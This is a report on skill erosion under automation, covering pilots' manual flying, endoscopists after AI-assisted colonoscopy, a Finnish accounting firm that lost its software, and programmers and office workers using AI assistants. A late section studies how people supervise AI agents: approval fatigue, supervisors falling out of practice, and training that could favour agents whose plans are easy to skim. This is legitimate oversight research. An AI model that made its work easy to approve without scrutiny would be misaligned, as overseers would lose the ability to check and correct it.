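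About 30% of the airlines in the sample, or roughly seven, admitted that they knew little about how well their own pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they did know, and that they trained pilots in manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. Advani questioned some of these answers. The sample is small, and managers have a reason to describe their own training favorably.

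According to comments that came with the survey, one obstacle was that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual practice on passenger flights. EASA likewise reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing. In a 2019 survey of pilots by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, only 36% said that their airline supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

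Airlines can restrict manual flying without banning it, however. Among IATA's respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% said their airline supported manual flying within specific limits, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas. The limits covered conditions such as bad weather, heavy traffic and fatigue, which the FAA would also want a captain to consider.

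Even where the airline allows practice, pilots worry about how it will look. Airlines routinely check recorded flight data for deviations from normal limits, and pilots flying by hand are more likely to exceed them. One respondent in Advani's survey said that pilots "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". Another said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, so those with the most to learn may be the most reluctant. RASG-PA advises airlines to accept larger deviations while pilots practise and improve, and to reassure them that they will not be punished for manual flying. An airline could do this and still follow EASA's advice if it used the data to judge its policy and not individual pilots.

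Airspace rules further limit opportunities for manual flying. Airlines require the autopilot where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, so pilots cannot hand-fly the cruise on most long flights. Pilots also increasingly use automation to follow precise satellite-based routes near airports. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 such procedures by the time of the 2016 audit, even as it encouraged manual flying. In a public notice, *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2020), the agency wrote that pilots would have fewer opportunities to practise in future.

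Simulators let pilots practice handling failures that nobody would create with passengers on board, which gives airlines a reason to move all the practice into them. Advani called simulators "fantastic tools" but also "very forgiving". They leave out much of what makes a real flight difficult, including changeable weather and traffic, fatigue, and surprise. Advani thought pilots build confidence mainly on real flights.

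Flight data can reveal habits that may not appear in a scheduled simulator test. In a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, Advani found that 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Advani did not consider this good handling, although their landings were not necessarily bad.

### Whether thirteen years of encouragement worked

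The mandatory measures changed what American airlines must teach, but there is much less evidence that encouragement changed what pilots do on ordinary flights. RASG-PA reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. That would be about 4% of a two-hour flight, so the FAA officials' estimate of 90% automation may have been too low. RASG-PA gives no earlier figure for the same airlines, so the average does not show whether manual flying has increased or declined.

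The FAA paid MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to survey airlines about how they had responded to the agency's 2017 alert. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training*, one of the questionnaires, includes questions about what airlines had changed and what data they had used to judge the effect. The FAA does not appear to have published the results.

Canada's regulator took a firmer approach and introduced a policy that requires pilots to demonstrate competent hand-flying in their annual checks, according to Halldale's *Training Highlights from ICAO A40*. The test gives pilots a reason to practise, but it cannot ensure that they do so on ordinary flights.

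International work has been slow. A 2019 proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, included recommendations for maintaining manual skills and called for a new panel on training and licensing (ICAO, 2019). ICAO set up the panel, which still had automation dependency on its list of work in April 2026 (Straume, 2026, *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*). In the United States, the FAA's list of draft circulars open for comment, *Flight Standards Service*, had none on manual flying as of its 23 November 2026 update.

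Encouragement from regulators has probably changed the policies of some airlines, but I see no good evidence that it has made pilots in general fly by hand more. Pilots have reasons not to practise, because flying by hand adds work and risks a mistake that the flight data will record against them, while the practice helps only if the automation fails on a later flight.

Airlines could gather better evidence without new equipment, since the three in RASG-PA's sample have already used flight data to measure manual flying. An airline could record how many minutes each pilot flies by hand per month, encourage practice in one of its fleets a year before the others, and then give pilots from every fleet the same unannounced failure in a simulator. It could also compare the fleets' deviations on passenger flights during that year to help address EASA's concern about the downsides of practice.

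## Endoscopists who worked with AI and then without it

Researchers in Poland compared the same professionals before and after they began to work with automation, which the modern simulator studies of pilots had not done. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported that doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This is the most discussed evidence that AI weakens a professional skill, but two later studies found no such drop, and a change in the patients may explain part of the drop in Poland.

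### What the detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

If two doctors see similar patients and one finds adenomas in 30% of them and the other in 20%, the second is probably missing some. The rate does not directly show what a doctor missed, because nobody knows how many adenomas each patient has. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* links a high detection rate to fewer cancers and deaths after colonoscopy.

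### Three months before and three months after

Four Polish centres installed the AI system in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The software analyses the camera image during the examination and marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors alternated between working with and without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

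They found adenomas in 226 of the 795 earlier patients and 145 of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk had expected a small effect at most, and said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

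### Waiting for the marker

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially for doctors who still practised it on many days. In the early flying experiments, people who had stopped flying altogether kept their basic control of an aircraft for longer than that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, although the paper's title refers to deskilling.

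Another possibility is that the doctors had come to depend on the marker. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when AI was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, argued in a letter to the journal that doctors wait for the software's cue instead of searching systematically. If they keep this habit in an examination without AI, they wait for a cue that doesn't come. Without AI, the doctor has to do the whole search, which consists almost entirely of noticing.

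In another letter, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable explanation that they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the marker may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues wrote that the Polish results show this already happening, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the doctors directed their attention.

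Researchers could test these ideas by tracking the same doctors' eyes on days without AI, before they have ever used it, after some weeks of use, and again after they give it up. They could also record examinations done without AI and run the software on the video afterwards. This would show whether the doctors failed to notice adenomas that were in plain view or inspected the bowel less thoroughly, so that the camera never passed over them.

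### Different patients, few doctors

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The additional patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

The recorded differences between the two groups do not settle this. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it, and the researchers adjusted for both. They could not adjust for missing information. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and nobody recorded how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, so nobody can check whether they had begun to hurry.

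The examinations with AI add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients, which was also lower than before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials found that AI raises the detection rate by about a fifth, according to the review *Colorectal Cancer*. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. The rates with and without AI could both have been low because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel the help from AI. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that AI may look better than it is in randomised trials because the doctors in the comparison groups have also grown used to it.

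The result also depends heavily on a few people. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average even when nothing else changes, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest.

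*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's other measures, which did not decline significantly. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance, which weakens the objection. Advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, held steady at about six per 100 examinations, but these are often large, so a less attentive doctor might still see them. If there was a loss, it probably involved mostly small adenomas, which are less dangerous.

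Budzyń and colleagues had anticipated many of these criticisms. They kept the study period short to leave little time for the doctors' skills to change for other reasons, and they called for randomised trials. In their December 2025 reply to the letters, they described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and wrote that researchers still had to determine whether the effect was genuine. That position is more cautious than what two of them had told the interviewer, and it fits the evidence better.

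### Follow-ups in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients, half of them done with AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

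An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as reassuring, but cautioned that the study covered a single centre and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. It also stated that the drop in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. Doctors may also improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

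*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter of February 2026, pointed out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it, and more large adenomas. The letter suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But a tumour is much harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the matching. If sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, that could also have raised the detection rate there.

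Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

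| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After AI was withdrawn, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had used it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have changed by anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a lasting loss as large as the 31% in Poland looks unlikely. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations each after they stopped using AI.

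Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians, whom AI did not help, paid little attention to its markers and so did not become dependent on them. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where the Polish doctors' detection may have fallen most. Together, the follow-ups make permanent deskilling less likely, but neither rules out a temporary lapse among doctors who alternate between working with and without AI.

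The evidence about trainees is even thinner. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the comparison involved only six people.

In other parts of medicine, researchers have mostly studied whether AI misleads doctors while they are using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which the AI's mistakes misled even doctors trained to use it critically. Sánchez relies on the Polish study alone for evidence about skill after AI is taken away. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*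 reports no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

### Better results while the AI is on

The best evidence that AI helps doctors comes from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, AI helped to find suspicious areas and sorted the examinations by whether they needed one radiologist or two.

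Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. The rest were interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. False alarms were equally rare in both groups, and Sánchez reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

The benefit to patients is less certain than those percentages make it seem. According to Sánchez's figures, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been slow-growing and would not have caused trouble for years. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

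Gommers and colleagues measured how well radiologists work with AI, but not how well they work after losing it. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on days when they had to work without it. AI could improve doctors' performance while it is on and weaken their performance when it is off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives. With AI they find them in 34%, but after some months they find them in only 24% when it is off. If the AI is on nine days in ten, the clinic's average rises to 33%. The average falls below the original 28% only if the AI is off more than six days in ten. But patients who come on a day without AI get a worse examination than they would have had before the clinic bought it.

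AI may help the most skilled doctors least, although they have the most skill to lose. In two recent randomised trials, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, AI did not significantly raise the detection rate of doctors who already found many adenomas.

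### Whether the unaided skill still matters

Some doctors doubt that losing such skills would be a problem. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said at an event, they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery (Tanner 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Eric Poon of Duke Health said at the same event that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

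Chehade's comparison works where the new method can compensate for its own failures, which AI in colonoscopy cannot yet do. The AI marks only what the camera shows, and it misses some growths that are in view. The doctor has to find those unaided, so a doctor who has stopped searching is a poorer safeguard even when the AI is working normally.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulator sessions with AI off, and track performance separately with and without it. Mori told a reporter that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now" (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Hospitals can find out whether practice helps more easily than airlines can, because a busy endoscopy clinic can measure its doctors' unaided detection rate within a few months, while an airline may wait years for a failure that tests its pilots.

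## An accounting firm that had to work without its software

Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who worked with AI on some days and without it on others, accountants at a Finnish firm lost their software for good in 2015. They had relied on it for about seven years and found that they could no longer do part of their job. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened from interviews held between 2016 and 2020. Relearning the work took the staff roughly two years and required help from the company that had sold the software.

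### What the software did

The researchers call the firm AccComp to hide its identity. It has nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about 130 million euros, and one of its units does accounting for other companies.

The software dealt with fixed assets, the buildings, machines and vehicles that a company uses for years. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over its life as depreciation. In Finland, a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and a different amount for tax. If it writes off, say, 10,000 euros a year on a machine in its accounts but only 7,000 for tax, the two records are 15,000 euros apart after five years. Unless someone has kept track of the gap, its source is hard to trace. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that the law and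 the tax office offer little practical advice on handling these differences, and accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

Before 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this work by hand. Then the firm bought a specialised program. An accountant entered an asset's price and the depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, matched the accounts to the tax figures and produced a report laid out like the official form. It even supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

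Senior managers withdrew the program, although it had never broken down, because they wanted the whole company on one accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had asked for certain features in the new system, but they did not know everything the old program did and so could not list it all. One accountant recalled that the people planning the change had left out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation.

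### What the accountants could no longer do

Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why the firm's balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences. An accountant whom the researchers call Amy said "we kind of didn't even know" that the program did this. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures now.

These accountants had far more time than a pilot whose autopilot disconnects, but they still failed at the first part of taking over, which is noticing that something is wrong. Like the people who forgot procedures in the older flying experiments, they had nothing to show them that they had left out a step, because a spreadsheet looks finished even when an allocation is missing.

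The accountants also had trouble explaining figures they had been submitting for years. When the head of the unit asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. The accountants were legally responsible for the tax reports, so the firm still needed them to be able to explain the figures.

Some of the accountants had probably never had the full skill. Sue, who had been with the firm for 15 years, had done the work by hand and forgotten much of it. Amy and a colleague had joined at about the time the firm got the program. In the 2023 article, the researchers say both had experience of standard cases but not of the finer points, while in 2018 they described one accountant as having no manual skills in this task to begin with. They count both forgetting and failing to learn as skill erosion, but a refresher course helps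 only people who once learned the skill.

Nobody knew the allocations were necessary, and the accountants said they had forgotten how to do the work. This is better evidence of lost skill than the errors in the reports. The errors alone do not prove it, because they had been frequent before 2008 too.

### How the loss fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden", in which someone chooses a quick remedy for a problem and so weakens a slower, more lasting one. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly comes to need more coffee.

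Fixed-asset accounting is tedious and difficult. Accountants can make it easier by practicing attentively until it becomes familiar, which takes a long time, or by handing it to a program, which helps at once. A firm could do both, but at AccComp the program gradually replaced this practice.

The accountants first came to trust the program because it made no mistakes that they could see. "There was no danger," Sue said, because it worked. They then paid less attention to the task. They no longer followed how the program reached its figures, and they made less effort to keep up with tax law. Amy recalled tuning out during internal training because the program already had the new rules built in. The accountants also sent reports to the tax office without examining them, and when the office had a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the program's answer.

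As they paid less attention, they forgot what they had known and did not keep up with changes. Doing the task by hand would then have been harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program and pay even less attention.

The managers' decisions created a second loop. The program saved time, the unit got more done, and nothing went visibly wrong, so the managers saw no reason to spend money on maintaining a skill that nobody seemed to need. Their one precaution was to appoint a "key user" who attended outside courses and passed the knowledge on. But they only encouraged the other accountants to attend and never tested them, which gave the accountants even less reason to pay attention.

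Nobody noticed because managers normally judge accountants by their reports, and the program produced good reports even when the accountant understood little. Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said the program was in a way "too perfect" (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*). A program that failed every few months would have annoyed everyone but kept the accountants in practice, much as frequent alarms did for Bainbridge's plant operators.

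The program could also show the steps behind a calculation when an accountant pressed a key, but the staff rarely used this feature. The researchers think it may even have encouraged reliance, since it reassured people that they could look up an explanation if they needed one. This is discouraging for designers who hope that explanations will keep people engaged with an AI system.

The value of the loops is debatable. Seven years without doing a difficult task is enough to explain why the accountants forgot how to do it. The loops are more useful for explaining why nobody corrected the problem, even though the accountants always had access to training, a manual and an expert colleague. But the researchers fitted the loops to the same interviews they had derived them from, and did not measure the strength of any link. They later showed the model to four people at two other accounting companies,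 who found it convincing, but that is much weaker evidence than a test.

### Relearning the work

The key user, who knew the task best, disliked the decision to drop the program and left the firm soon afterwards. The head of the unit was still highly proficient, but the most important remaining source of knowledge was the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without their work.

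The accountants also taught themselves by studying the tax rules and the old program's manual, and by asking colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. They could still open old client files in the program, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated its figures. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on courses at the chamber of commerce, and this time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals so that the knowledge would not again depend on one person.

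By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The researchers do not report whether or when the accountants regained everything they had known before 2008. They give no figure for the cost, which included the consultants' fees, the courses and a lot of working time. One accountant who had handled fixed assets only as a sideline now spent most of her time on them, and did not like it. John, the team leader, called the period "really excruciating".

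The firm was able to recover mainly because it had time. The missing allocations went unnoticed for months, perhaps a year, and the firm could still correct them. The crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft was close to a stall. The accountants also had written rules and, more usefully, years of finished examples. They could calculate a figure by hand, compare it with the program's and find their mistakes. They could also hire experts, because the vendor had to understand the task to sell the program. If the vendor had gone out of business, the firm would have had only the head of the unit, a few colleagues and laws that, according to the researchers, give little practical guidance.

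AccComp still tried to automate the more repetitive fixed-asset work by adding functions to its new system. It also changed how its teams shared knowledge so that they relied less on their leader. The accounting manager called the episode "a good return to the roots", but also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". He may well be right, since the labour the program saved over seven years could easily have outweighed two hard years of relearning. Without figures for either, nobody can say whether the firm lost money overall.

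AccComp could probably have had most of the benefit at much less risk. In their interview with Athow, Penttinen and his colleague Joona Ruissalo recommend workshops on unusual cases, training without the automation, and audits in which employees must justify the system's results. They had not tested these measures at AccComp. In a simple version, each accountant could have done one client's fixed assets by hand every year and compared the result with the program's. Anyone who did not know about the allocations would have found out within a year without harming a client, whereas airlines cannot practise so safely on passenger flights.

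### One firm, and a government department

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and only four of them had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the program's use. It is also uncertain how long the firm used the program, since the figure is over a decade in the 2018 paper and seven years in the 2023 article. The new accounting system may also have caused some of the confusion that the researchers attribute to lost skill.

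Nobody knows how common such cases are. The researchers came across this one by accident, while interviewing the firm about automation in general, and companies rarely let outsiders study their failures. They would also have had much less reason to write about a firm that dropped a program and carried on without trouble. In their 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which long use of decision aids left auditors knowing less, but also one in which company-wide planning software caused no deskilling. They suggest that the findings conflict partly because the loss stays hidden while the software is running. That is plausible, but almost any negative result could be explained away like this unless someone tests the workers with the software off. They propose a better study comparing firms that dropped the same program with firms that kept it.

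In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred a much larger organisation, the Pentagon, from using the AI company Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out, because of a dispute over limits on their military use. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes staff who resisted the order or delayed carrying it out. An official said that some tasks Anthropic's model Claude had handled, such as searching large datasets, were now being done by hand in Excel, which the Finnish accountants had also fallen back on. The head of a contracting company said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

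The Pentagon's staff complained about lost productivity and wasted effort, but the report does not mention anyone who had forgotten how to do the work. They had had little time to forget, since Anthropic had announced its defence contract only the previous July. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved to other AI models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The accountants had to relearn their task because their firm did not replace the old program with a similar one. An organisation that can switch to another AI supplier avoids this relearning, but it does not find out whether its staff could work without AI.

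## Programmers and office workers who use AI assistants and agents

The Finnish accountants lost a skill during the seven years that a program did their work. People who use AI on an unfamiliar task may never acquire the skill it requires, and experimenters have measured this shortfall in skill after about an hour. There is much less evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or on how many mistakes people miss when they supervise AI agents.

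### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. All the programmers then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

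The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI got more practice. They typically had to fix three errors during the tasks, while those with AI typically ran into one. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members finished the second task and four people in the other group ran out of time.

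With so few participants, the true gap could reasonably be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. But Shen and Tamkin had registered their plan in advance, and a pilot with 20 people had found a gap in the same direction. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant.

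| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
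| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. Typing the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so trying to understand seems to matter more than the time spent.

The programmers chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may be people who would have learned more anyway. To find out whether asking for explanations prevents the loss, researchers would have to pick some participants at random and tell them to ask only for explanations.

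The experiment also differed from a job because the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and nobody needed Trio afterwards. A programmer who uses a library every week has many more chances to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which need less from the programmer, but they tested only a chat assistant.

### Students who had to work without AI

Experiments in schools and universities have had more mixed results. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that Turkish secondary-school pupils who had used a general-purpose chatbot did worse once they had to work without it. Pupils whose chatbot was designed as a tutor largely avoided this.

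In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection had strong evidence of cause and effect. They distinguish between students who have AI produce their work and students who use it to understand new material. AI was more likely to help those trying to understand the material, but neither use improved learning consistently.

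In one paper, beginners at Canadian universities who had AI generate complete programs did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the solution. Another paper studied an American maths platform with text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The researchers did not observe anyone using a chatbot, but they studied ordinary coursework rather than a single laboratory session.

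By contrast, American college students who used general chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. In January 2026, the economist Deming could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 and saw some cause for optimism (*The education of an AI skeptic*, 2026).

These studies cover short periods. The American students whose gains lasted took their follow-up tests three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term gains. They also found that AI often made learning more enjoyable without increasing how much students learned, so students' impressions are a poor measure of their learning.

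The convenience of AI help may contribute to the loss of skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it was more convenient, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The researchers had tested everyone beforehand, so they could compare progress as well as final scores. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have done worse because they found the puzzles harder.

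### What workers report about their own thinking

The evidence on office workers is weaker. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed people who used generative AI at work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) says that respondents with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it.

The survey fits the older research on complacency, but it doesn't show that AI makes people worse at thinking. The workers judged their own thinking, and nobody tested them without the AI. The survey also can't show that trust in AI caused people to think less, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thought anyway.

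Programmers had similar worries before agents became common. Many participants in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) liked learning faster with AI but feared that they would rely on it too much and be left with gaps in their knowledge.

### The argument that supervision of agents defeats itself

An AI agent carries out a long task by itself. If a programmer asks for a new feature, the agent may read dozens of files, change some of them, run commands and test the result, stopping now and then to ask permission. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

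*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has done so far and what it will do next. The supervisor also has to know the task well enough to foresee what could go wrong at each decision.

Much of that information is in the agent's written reasoning, commands and file changes. But the record is long and scattered across the system, and the agent produces it faster than a person can review it. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and after enough harmless requests people stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The supervisors also fall out of practice, like the operators Bainbridge described.

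Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, which would make supervision even worse.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues presents no new data, and some of its claims have much better support than others. Decades of experiments on older automation back the claim that people who only watch an automated system lose track of the situation. Developers confirm that they can't read everything agents produce. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that using agents erodes a supervisor's skill, but they rely mainly on workers' own accounts and on studies of other kinds of AI and automation. One of those studies measured brain activity in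 people writing essays with a chatbot. They describe the training problem as a potential one and cite no measurement of it.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than this evidence. If supervisors do lose skill, it is probably because they have stopped practising the task, and an employer can give them time to practise. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend regular work without AI.

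### How developers supervise agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The researchers and twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft. Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews several times, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two papers are not independent.

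Most of the developers never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked. They put their effort into writing instructions, agreeing a plan with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces beforehand, and into reviewing the finished code. This is sensible, because the agent finishes a small piece quickly and a person can check it more easily. But some developers took shortcuts in the review, assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

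One developer wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, but spent quite a while working out the code because the agent had written it. This is a mild case of the out-of-the-loop problem, since the developer knew how to program but had never learned how this program worked. Another developer avoided the problem by reading and approving every line, because colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

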